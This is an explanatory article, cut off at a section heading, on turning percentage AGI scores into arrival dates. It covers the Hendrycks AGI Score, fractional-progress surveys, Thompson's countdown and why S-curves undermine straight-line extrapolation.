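# Extrapolating AGI percentage scores into arrival dates

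## How two percentage scores become a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives one common definition, AI that can match humans at most tasks. It also notes that people in the field call the date when they expect AGI their "timeline". Timelines are hard to compare because two people who name different years may also mean different things by AGI.

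A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety tried to remove that difficulty by measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them, and turns this definition into an AGI Score from 0% to 100%. The group scored two OpenAI language models, giving 27% to GPT-4 (2023) and 57% to GPT-5 (2025).

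Two dated scores are enough to draw a straight line to the end of the scale, and this line reaches 100% in January 2029. The date's reliability depends first of all on how the scores are produced.

### The ten components

The scale takes its outline from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They mainly used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, which suggests that the tests in a group draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory and visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, below those. Around 2000, publishers revised almost all the major intelligence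 tests that clinicians give to individuals along these lines, so the theory has a long record of use, though some psychologists criticize it.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten components from the broad abilities in CHC theory and give each a maximum of 10 points. The correspondence is loose in places. For instance, their General Knowledge component covers ground that the theory divides between two broad abilities, comprehension-knowledge and domain-specific knowledge. Factor analysis of human test-takers also doesn't imply that each ability deserves a tenth of the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues present equal weights as one reasonable option among many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that audits competing definitions of AGI, likewise distinguishes CHC theory, which originated independently of AI, from the adaptation of the tests, the weights and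 the certification of results, which are later choices made for AI. It credits the scheme with fixing its ten domains in advance, so that no system can pass by excelling on a favourable subset.

Within each component, narrower abilities are worth one to six points each. Science is worth two points. A system earns one point for proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and both points for proficiency in two or more. It can show proficiency by scoring 5, the top mark, on the relevant Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit, provided it has not memorised the answers. Commonsense is also worth two points, but a system gets both or neither. To get them, it must score above 85% on a public dataset of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about ordinary moral judgements.

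The definition is a collection of task descriptions with example questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient for earning the points. They expect people to grade systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They accept that graders will differ. Anyone can issue an estimate of the AGI Score, and readers can decide whether the grader's judgement was reasonable.

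These are the scores that they gave.

| Component (maximum 10) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems: deduction, induction, theory of mind, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 | 7 |
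| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images in attention | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning lastingly from new experience | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, and recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
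| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, both of which GPT-4 lacked. Another 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

### Drawing the line

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 877 days later, on 7 August 2025. The score rose 30 points in that time, which is one point every 29.2 days, or about 12.5 points a year. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%. At the same pace, gaining those points would take another 1,257 days, until 15 January 2029. Reaching 95% would take only 38 more points and would happen in August 2028.

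In general, if two systems released D days apart score a and b, the line reaches 100% after a further

D × (100 − b) / (b − a)

days, counted from the release of the later system. Call the version with 27 and 57 the baseline line. It is an illustration of what the arithmetic yields, and anyone who wants to read January 2029 as an arrival date has to grant several things that the arithmetic does not supply.

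One assumption is that every point stands for an equal step. This is doubtful even within a component, because many points depend on thresholds. A system that improves from a 3 to a 4 on a chemistry exam gains nothing, while the next improvement of the same size may earn a point. Speech recognition went from none of its four points to all four between the two models. The assumption looks even weaker across components. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary research and engineering can probably close all the gaps except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough. (Adam Khoja is a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott works for *AI Frontiers*, which published the essay.) If they are right, ten of the missing 43 points differ in kind from the rest, but the line allows 29 days for every point.

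The rate also has to stay constant. There is no score for any model between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table cannot show whether the 30 points came steadily or in a burst. A burst is quite possible, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. Khoja and Hiscott use these models as their example of a "standard breakthrough", the size of advance they think long-term memory requires. Reasoning and mathematics together account for 13 of the 30 points. If reasoning models were the main source of that gain, the past rate already includes the gain from one breakthrough, and a forecaster who projects it to 2029 is implicitly assuming more of them. Khoja and Hiscott also list image and audio support among GPT-5's main improvements, but a developer can add these only once and then refine them.

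The scores of 27 and 57 may not measure the same thing in the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 difficult to compare directly, because before GPT-5 came out, models were already scoring near the maximum on most of the tests where GPT-3 had a non-trivial score. It also could not obtain results for the original March 2023 release of GPT-4 on one standard set of science questions. The AGI Score avoids part of this problem because it compares each model with a human adult rather than with the previous model. However, Hendrycks and colleagues label the older model only as "GPT-4 (2023)", and the baseline line depends on taking that to mean the 14 March release. If the scores belong to a version from later that year, each day the starting date moves later makes the projected arrival date 43/30, or about 1.4, days earlier. GPT-5 answered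 in its "Auto" mode, and its slower "thinking" mode often takes a long time to respond, so the choice of mode could plausibly raise one component score and lower another. Graders can also use the best tests available at the time, which keeps the definition current but means that a grader in 2027 may apply different tests from those used in 2025.

Both models also come from one company, OpenAI. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations (confidently stated falsehoods). Khoja and Hiscott report that it hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of specific factual knowledge, while Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often, though still more than people do. A line through the best system at each date, from any company, might therefore start or end at a different score. Treating the baseline line as the pace of the whole field adds the assumption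 that OpenAI's progress matches it.

Last, 100% has to be worth dating, which depends on what a full score would signify.

### Small errors, large shifts

The extrapolated date also depends on the two scores being accurate, and GPT-5's score has appeared in two versions. When Hendrycks announced the definition in October 2025, he described GPT-4 as "27% of the way to AGI" and gave GPT-5 58%. The current paper still gives 58% in its discussion section, but its component scores add up to 57%. With 57%, the line reaches 100% in January 2029. With 58%, it gets there 69 days earlier, in November 2028.

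An error in GPT-5's score shifts the projected arrival date more than an equal error in GPT-4's. A higher GPT-5 score makes the line steeper and leaves fewer points to gain, and both effects bring the date forward. An extra point for GPT-4 only makes the line flatter, which delays the projected arrival by 43 days.

| GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points per year | Line reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 57 | 12.5 | January 2029 |
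| 27 | 58 | 12.9 | November 2028 |
| 24 | 60 | 15.0 | April 2028 |
| 30 | 54 | 10.0 | March 2030 |
| 30 | 60 | 12.5 | October 2028 |
| 24 | 54 | 12.5 | April 2029 |

If the graders were three points too generous to GPT-4 and three points too harsh on GPT-5, the date is April 2028. With both errors reversed, it is March 2030, almost two years later. Errors in the same direction matter much less (last two rows), because a uniformly strict or lenient grader leaves the slope unchanged and shifts the date by about three months either way. The larger shifts come from grading the two models by different standards, which is easy to imagine when people grade by hand and only one of the models can see and hear.

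The three-point error is only an illustration, because Hendrycks and colleagues attach no margin of error to either total. But it is smaller than the four points given to each of several single items, including induction, image and video perception, speech recognition and avoiding hallucinations. GPT-5 received two points for induction (solving visual puzzles) and two for perception. Another grader who gave it one point for induction and three for perception would reach the same total. A grader who gave it one point for each would lower the total by two points, which alone moves the date by about five months.

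The two scores can't be used to estimate the error in the January 2029 date, so any error bar has to be based on other information. When a forecaster fits a line to many observations, the distances between the points and the line (the residuals) show how far a typical observation strays. The usual formula divides the sum of the squared residuals by n − 2, where n is the number of observations, because fitting a slope and an intercept uses up two of them. With only two scores, the line passes through both points exactly, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The line fits perfectly only because there is so little data, and any number of curves would fit just as well.

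### What the authors say about arrival

Nobody of note seems to have published this line as a forecast, but the inference is tempting, and the way people talk about the scores encourages it. "27% of the way to AGI" describes progress as distance travelled, as does the subtitle of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, which describes the field as "already halfway to AGI". Someone who thinks of the scores this way and hears that 30 of the 100 points took 877 days will work out an arrival date unprompted.

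In the paper itself, Hendrycks and colleagues offer the total score for convenience but warn that it "could be misleading", because a simple sum can hide a critical failure in one ability. Their example is a system with an AGI Score of 90% but 0% on long-term memory storage, which would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting the scores for all ten components along with the total. They also warn that people may misjudge when AGI will arrive if they mistake workarounds for real breadth. Developers often use a strength to cover for a weakness, as when a system with no lasting memory rereads a very long record of past work at every session.

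The paper's only statement about timing is that the remaining barriers make a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". The baseline extrapolation is consistent with that, since it reaches about 72% in October 2026. But almost any forecast would be consistent with it, so this agreement doesn't support the extrapolation.

In the essay with Hiscott, Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The baseline line crosses 95% in August 2028, close to his even-odds date. This agreement is weak evidence for either date, because two methods that start from the same pair of scores can reach the same year for unrelated reasons. The line extends the trend in the total score, while Khoja and Hiscott went through the components on which the models lose many points, asked how fast systems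 were improving on related tests, and judged whether each gap called for routine engineering, a standard breakthrough or a change of paradigm. Khoja also leaves a 20% chance that the threshold will still be uncrossed at the end of 2030. The opposite three-point errors in the table above move the line's 95% date only between December 2027 and September 2029, so grading errors are evidently not his main source of uncertainty.

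### The missing third score

A third score would test the line better than any further analysis of the existing two, because it would give the first measure of how far a score falls from the line. None seems to have appeared. A copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' project page dated 19 August 2026, a little over a year after GPT-5's release, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Some people have offered impressions of newer models instead of scores. When *AI Frontiers* cross-posted the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja added an undated note saying that the latest batch of models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he didn't give a score for any of them. In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd still relies on GPT-5's score of 57%. He expects OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.4, to do better when it runs inside an agentic harness (software that lets a model use tools and carry on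 a task over many steps), with the largest improvement on memory. He highly doubts that it would reach 100%. Both remarks suggest that scores will rise, as nearly every forecast would, but neither is precise enough to show whether the rate is 12 points a year rather than 5 or 20.

Todd's mention of the harness also shows why a third score might not settle much at first. If a system keeps notes in files between sessions and consults them well, a grader could count this as long-term memory storage or as one of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Up to ten points depend on that decision, and ten points correspond to almost ten months on the baseline line. The audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* found that the definition also does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A new model's score would be comparable with the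 earlier two only if the grader applied the 2025 standard to such questions. Ideally, the grader would also regrade GPT-5 at the same time.

The line at least gives interim predictions of about 70% in August 2026 and 82% in August 2027, so regrading GPT-5 and grading one current model would be enough to begin checking it.

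## Earlier attempts to extrapolate a fraction of progress

People were extrapolating dates from fractions of progress well before the AGI Score existed. The baseline line can't be checked yet because there is no third score, but some of the older extrapolations use the same arithmetic and are old enough to check.

### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) compared how far AI had come in twenty years with how far it still had to go to match human abilities. He had worked as an AI researcher until 1993 and had just attended a conference on his old specialty, probabilistic methods. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true. He guessed that work on probability had covered 5 to 10% of the distance since the early 1990s, with no noticeable acceleration.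 A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

He kept asking specialists he met at talks and workshops the question until 2017, about 15 people in all. He wanted them to judge their field as it was understood twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redefine a field around whatever has gone well. Melanie Mitchell put analogical reasoning at 5%, Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%, and Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at less than 1%. Boi Faltings replied that programs had already passed human level twenty years earlier in his field, constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling).

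If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same average pace, the whole distance takes T/f years, which leaves

T/f − T

years to go. Mitchell's 5% in twenty years makes 400 years for the whole distance and 380 still to go. She answered in 2012, so her subfield would reach human level in 2392. This is the baseline line's formula with a starting score of zero, applied to an expert's impression instead of graded tasks.

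Hanson concluded that if 5 to 10% was typical, human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. He repeated his estimate of a century or more in a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

### The same division, 36 years or 372

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence about when advanced AI might arrive, later applied the division to Hanson's list and to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The survey asked respondents how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. The group could use 107 of the 111 answers. To get one date from many subfields, it assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

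| Answers used | Median years from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 24 | 2044 |

Part of this spread comes from dividing by a small number. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the group kept extending as answers came in, lists fifteen answers that fit the formula. When they are sorted by the date each one implies, the middle answer is Mitchell's. Her answer implies 380 years, and subtracting the eight years from 2012 to 2020 gives the 372. The next lower answer, the 5 to 10% from the conference, implies about 239 years at its midpoint, and the answers of 10% imply about 175. The headline figure could therefore have been a century or two lower if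 a few respondents had given slightly higher percentages. Answering 4% instead of 6% adds 167 years to the total. The baseline line is less sensitive than this because GPT-5's AGI Score is much higher than these percentages.

The length of the window matters as much. Suppose a hypothetical researcher with five years in a subfield thinks it has covered 15% of the distance to human level in that time. The 2016 survey's arithmetic then puts human level 24 years after 2020. For a hypothetical colleague with twenty years in the same subfield who answers 12%, the figure is 143 years. Their fractions hardly differ, yet their dates closely match the medians for newcomers and veterans. Both could be roughly right about the past if nearly all the progress of those twenty years came in the last five. The newcomer's date then assumes that the recent pace will last, while the veteran's assumes that it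 will fall back to the twenty-year average.

AI Impacts suggests that experienced researchers may imply later dates because progress has sped up, or because newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. The survey can't separate the two explanations, but in 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. In Hanson's survey, four of the nine people who commented on the pace (44%) said the same. Nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed a speed-up. The four who had noticed one answered in 2014 or later, and three of them said it had happened in the previous few years. The formula uses only the average pace over the window, so if the acceleration continued, all the dates in the table are too late.

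The choice of respondents also affects the results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the early surveys and gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a sample chosen by no objective criterion. Hanson's list included subfields that nobody named in the 2016 survey, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. The 2016 survey had the opposite bias. It went only to machine learning researchers, so it would have missed any slower-moving field outside machine learning that human-level AI turns out to need.

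Before that survey, Katja Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, asked why researchers asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years when the fractions implied centuries. She wondered whether Hanson's conversational method drew people towards his own view, and whether people are overoptimistic when asked when a project will finish. She also suggested that they might use two scales at once. Someone who expects progress to grow by a steady percentage each year may not see that as "acceleration", even though the yearly steps keep getting larger.

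The 2016 survey asked both kinds of question, and the median answers matched. Researchers gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, which is 36 years from 2020, the same as the figure from the fractions. Asking for a fraction therefore doesn't by itself produce estimates of centuries, and the sample and the window seem to explain those estimates better. The exact match is probably partly luck, because other ways of asking for the date gave less consistent results. The fractions were not very coherent either. Answers from people who named machine learning as a whole as their subfield implied 32 years, while answers from people who named a narrow part of it implied 44. The broad answers should give the later date, because if the whole field reaches human level, its parts should have reached it too.

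### The computing power hidden in the trend

Mark Xu, in a piece based on interviews with the AI forecaster Carl Shulman, argued that the method behind the 372-year figure gives absurd results. He opens with the example of a dollar invested at 10% a year, which takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. After 217 years it has reached $1 billion, a tenth of the target. An investor who divided 217 years by a tenth, as Hanson's method does, would expect the total to be 2,174 years, although only 24 remain.

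The division works if the investor counts tenfold increases instead of dollars. There are ten of them between $1 and $10 billion, so $10 is a tenth of the way. The money reaches $10 in 24 years, which gives an estimate of 240 years for the whole journey, and that is about right. A straight line can therefore give a good forecast or be off by a factor of nine, depending on the unit used to measure the fraction.

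Xu then turns to AI. Extrapolating from the two decades before 2012 means assuming that the coming centuries will resemble them, and in those decades the computing power available to AI researchers grew enormously, by something like a factor of 1,000. A forecaster who keeps the rate of progress therefore also keeps the growth in computing that went with it. Xu works out what that growth comes to over 372 years from two long-run trends:

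- The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which multiplies the money available for the largest training run by about 10^5.
- The price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, which multiplies what each dollar buys by about 10^48.

Together they give a factor of 10^53. He leaves out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would make the factor larger. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations, so in the 2390s a single training run could use 10^76. That is vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce the human brain, and far more than ordinary computers could have performed with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth.

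Xu argues that human intelligence can't require 10^76 operations, since evolution produced it with fewer. He drops the assumption that the experts' fractions rise linearly with these inputs, and proposes that they rise slowly at first and steeply near the end. For example, chimpanzee brains are more than a tenth the size of human brains, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan, yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to human level.

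The obvious reply is that computing power may not be what limits AI. A faster machine is little help to someone who doesn't know which program to write. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, notes that the writer Vernor Vinge based his 1993 predictions on hardware trends and conceded ten years later that the software might still be missing when the hardware arrived. If progress depends mainly on ideas, the growth in computing between 1992 and 2012 was incidental, and AI might need centuries of further research however powerful computers become. Hanson can't easily make this reply, though, because he has suggested that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas for algorithms and that most of these have to wait for hardware good enough to explore them.

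Given the reply, Xu shows only that three beliefs are inconsistent: that the experts' fractions grow steadily with time, that growing computing power drives that growth, and that 5% in twenty years is about right. Rejecting any one of them resolves the inconsistency but doesn't yield a new date.

The argument is also weaker for the shorter estimates. For the 142-year median, Xu gets about 10^43 operations, which he still considers extremely high but more arguable. For the 36-year median, the same two trends give a factor of only about 10^5 and a training run of about 10^28 operations, which is not absurd.

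Xu objects to the 36-year figure for a different reason. The computing power behind the largest models had recently been growing about tenfold a year, mostly because developers were spending more, and that growth can't continue for thirty years. Because the inputs that drove past progress must grow more slowly, a line fitted to the years of fast growth may reach its target too early. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives an idea of the size of this effect. In its model, which uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget to 2030, slower growth moves the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, though the paper describes the scenario as primarily illustrative. The baseline line's date of January 2029 likewise depends on the assumption that whatever drove progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 keeps growing as it did.

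### A countdown that slowed near the top

Hanson's dates are too distant to check, but Alan Thompson, a consultant and commentator on AI, has published a percentage for years that is now close to 100. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026), he raises it whenever an announcement persuades him that AI has moved closer to AGI. He relies on his own judgement and does not assign set points to particular tasks. He defines AGI as AI that performs at the level of an average human and can also act on the physical world through a body. His definition requires less cognitive ability and more physical ability than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which he criticised on both counts in October 2025.

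*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 92% in March 2025 and 94% in July 2025. At that rate, the remaining six points would take another twelve months, and the countdown would reach 100% in July 2026. It stood at 98% that month. A copy of the countdown from March 2025 already shows the 92% figure, so Thompson did not add it later.

This result depends on the choice of months. The countdown had reached 94% in April 2025, and a line from March to April would have given July 2025. For a fairer test, the table below follows a rule set in advance. It takes the last reading in each July and December since 2022, extends a line through it from the reading a year earlier, and compares the projected date with what Thompson's page showed when that date arrived.

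| Line drawn in | Reading a year earlier | Reading then | Line reaches 100% | Reading on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 31 | 39 | mid-2030 | not yet due |
| July 2023 | 39 | 54 | August 2026 | 98 |
| December 2023 | 39 | 64 | May 2025 | 94 |
| July 2024 | 54 | 76 | August 2025 | 94 |
| December 2024 | 64 | 88 | June 2025 | 94 |
| July 2025 | 76 | 94 | November 2025 | 96 |
| December 2025 | 88 | 96 | June 2026 | 97 |
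| July 2026 | 94 | 98 | January 2027 | not yet due |

All six lines whose predicted dates have passed were too early. The countdown still stood at 99% in a copy of the page updated on 11 November 2026, so the line from December 2023 was off by at least 18 months. The misses were small in points, between two and six, but they became long delays because the countdown has slowed. It rose 22 points in the year to July 2024, 18 in the next year and four in the year after that.

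The earliest entries seem to err in the other direction. A line through the first two dated ones, 20% in August 2017 and 30% in November 2020, reaches 100% in 2043. A forecaster following the rule would have first predicted a date decades away, then one less than a year and a half away, and then, for two years, one that was always a few months away.

Readers made similar forecasts at the time, so these failures aren't a product of hindsight. In 2023 they sent Thompson four extrapolations of the countdown. Two came from GPT-4, which gave 18 July 2025 when asked in June and 26 January 2025 when asked in December. The countdown stood at 94% and 88% on those dates. Another reader's chart gave July 2026, when the countdown stood at 98%. The last reader fitted a polynomial, a curve that can bend, and got October 2026, when it stood at 99%. All four forecasts missed, and the polynomial came closest.

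Thompson put his countdown at 48% when GPT-4 came out and at 94% when GPT-5 did, a gain of 46 points, with six left, over the same 877 days that the baseline line covers. The formula that gives January 2029 for the AGI Score gives late November 2025 for the countdown. Thompson's readings describe the whole field and the AGI Scores describe two OpenAI models, but that hardly accounts for a gap of three years. Most of the gap comes from different ideas of what 100% means and how much each advance should count.

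The countdown slowed at least partly because the remaining points were mostly for physical abilities, so better language models no longer raised the score. When models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the countdown stayed at 94%. The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, in September 2026 didn't change it either. By then Thompson was crediting a humanoid robot with tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes it had never seen, and reserving the last point for furniture assembly. In hardware tests he cites, GPT-6 Astra controlled a pair of robot arms and put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but its success rate for inserting parts to millimetre tolerances was only 10%.

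Thompson's scoring may explain the rest of the slowdown. In February 2025 he wrote that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as humanoid robots and multimodal models came together. In October 2026 he was waiting for a demonstration of assembly that "looks imminent". In his table of average human abilities, assembling IKEA furniture is ticked off for 2026, but his notes from the same autumn list that milestone as open. He also scores in whole percentages, so the only step up from 99% is 100%. In an October entry he described a method that lets a model keep learning without forgetting as supplying one of the last missing pieces, but he could not raise the score without completing the countdown.

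One person's countdown shows that a percentage can rise every year, with each reading close to the previous projection, while the arrival date implied by a straight line keeps turning out wrong. It doesn't show that the AGI Score, which has stated tasks, will also stall.

Software managers know a version of this as the "90% syndrome". Modern Analyst, a site for business analysts, describes it as something of an industry joke, in which a programmer is 90% done for weeks on end. Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, studied it with a simulation of software development that he applied to a NASA project. He traced the problem to the combination of underestimating the job and measuring progress poorly, because managers couldn't see the state of the work. For example, a team that expects a job to take 100 days, and reports progress by the days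 it has spent, will report 90% on day 90. If the job really takes 150 days, the team is then only 60% done, and the last 10% on its reports will take another 60 days. The AGI Score at least comes with a fixed list of what remains, but a forecaster who allows the same time for every point will also underestimate the time left if the last points are the slow ones.

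## Why a scale that ends at 100% defeats a straight line

A score can rise slowly near the top of a test even when the ability behind it grows as fast as ever. For example, a test might have 100 tasks at five levels of difficulty, each one step harder than the last, with 5 tasks at the easiest level, then 20, 50, 20 and 5. A system that gains one step of ability a year solves 5 tasks after one year, 25 after two, 75 after three, 95 after four and all 100 after five. A graph of its score looks like a stretched S, although its ability grows at a constant rate. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the second and third scores expects the system to reach 100% six months after the third, but it takes two years.

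The shape of the curve depends on the mix of tasks. With 20 tasks at each of the five levels, the same system would gain 20 points a year, and a straight line would be right up to 100%. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles published in 2019, has much less even levels. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than 90% of systems solve its simplest puzzles. It puts success rates at 40 to 60% when objects have to be moved or turned, and below 10% when a puzzle needs several steps of abstract reasoning. Scores stayed under 20% for five years, until 2024.

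Test designers can choose how much their questions vary in difficulty, but either choice has a drawback. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* points out that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive only to systems near that level. Questions of very different difficulty cover a wider range, but leave few questions at each level, so the results are noisy. Nobody seems to have measured how hard the AGI Score's tasks are for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to cover the abilities of a well-educated adult, which doesn't guarantee that their difficulty for AI systems is evenly spread.

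### Ability and score in one formula

Psychologists who design exams describe the relation between ability and score with item response theory, a family of statistical models in which an "item" is a single question. They treat ability as latent, which means that nobody observes it directly and a statistician has to infer it from the answers. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the theory to AI systems. Leaving guesswork aside, a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

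P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A fuller version adds a minimum chance of success to account for guessing, which is about a quarter for four-option questions.

With a = 1, the formula gives these chances:

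| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

One unit of ability adds 23 points in the middle of the table and fewer than 3 at the right-hand end.

Solving the formula for ability gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

The left-hand side is the logit of p, which rises by the same amount for every unit of ability and has no upper or lower limit. Going from 50% to 55% raises the logit by 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 0.75, almost four times as much. Going from 95% to 99% raises it by another 1.65. When Epoch AI compared GPT-4 with GPT-5 in percentage points, it conceded that a gain from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more significant than one from 50% to 55%.

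Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same formula for a whole benchmark instead of a single question. They do so because they expect a model's score to rise roughly in line with its capability, except where the benchmark is far too hard or far too easy and the score stays at 0% or 100%. An S-curve joins these three stretches smoothly. They add that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S over time. Scores may also level off below 100%, because even a perfect system loses points wherever the answer key is wrong.

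### Four curves through the same two scores

GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% fall on either side of the scale's midpoint, where an S-curve is steepest and looks most like a straight line. Four simple curves pass exactly through both scores.

| Curve | What stays constant | August 2026 | August 2027 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | The score grows by 36% a year | 77.8 | over 100 | March 2027 | May 2027 |
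| Straight line | The score gains 12.5 points a year | 69.5 | 82.0 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| Straight line in logits | The odds, p/(1 − p), grow by 70% a year | 69.3 | 79.3 | August 2030 | never |
| Shrinking gap | The missing points fall by 20% a year | 65.5 | 72.3 | May 2035 | never |

The logit of 27% is −0.99 and that of GPT-5's 57% is 0.28, a rise of 1.28 in 877 days. The logit of 95% is 2.94, which is 2.66 higher than GPT-5's and would take another 1,829 days to reach at the same pace. On this logit curve, the score rises by about 13 points a year at GPT-5's level but by only 2.5 points a year at 95%, even though the underlying ability keeps growing at the same rate.

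The dates for 95% run from March 2027 to May 2035, a range of just over eight years. The three-point grading errors considered earlier moved the straight line's 95% date over a range of only 21 months, so the choice of curve matters far more than the grading. None of these dates is a forecast. The exponential curve is wrong by mid-2027, because it passes 100%, but that doesn't make it wrong before then.

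The logit curve and the shrinking-gap curve approach 100% but never reach it, even though a system may eventually solve every task on a real test. Since the AGI Score moves in whole points, a forecaster could count 99.5% as 100%. The logit curve reaches 99.5% in January 2035 and the shrinking-gap curve in October 2045.

All four curves fit both scores perfectly, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. A score from between the two releases would have been of limited help, because in late May 2024, halfway between the releases, the curves range only from 39% to 44%.

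The missing third score would help with some of the choices. A score for a model from August 2026 could count against exponential growth or the shrinking gap, which are 12 points apart by then. It couldn't separate the straight line from the logit curve, which differ by 0.2 points that month and by less than three a year later. Those two are almost eight points apart in August 2028, but by then the straight line's date for 95% will have arrived, so a forecaster would learn which fits better too late to use it.

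Even a longer series of scores doesn't always show whether a straight line or an S-curve fits better. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight line and two S-curves to the record scores on five well-known benchmarks, with seven to ten records for each. The S-curves were the logistic curve given above and the Gompertz curve, which slows down earlier and approaches its ceiling more gradually. The paper compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards closeness to the data and penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as negligible.

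The best and worst of the three were 1.1 apart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1.5 apart on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The straight line did clearly better than the S-curves on MATH, a collection of harder problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, both S-curves did much better than the line but were only 0.1 apart.

The ceilings in these fits are no more reliable. For HumanEval, a programming test, Krakauer's best curve levels off at 104%, which no system can score. For GPQA Diamond, it levels off at 92%. His data ended in December 2025, and by the following August *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, listed a best score of 94.6%. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulation. A curve that levels off, fitted to the first 100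 rounds, put the slowdown too early, under-predicted the next 400 rounds, and did worse than a curve that keeps rising. Knowing that a score must eventually flatten is therefore little help to a forecaster until the slowdown appears in the data.

### What the logit takes for granted

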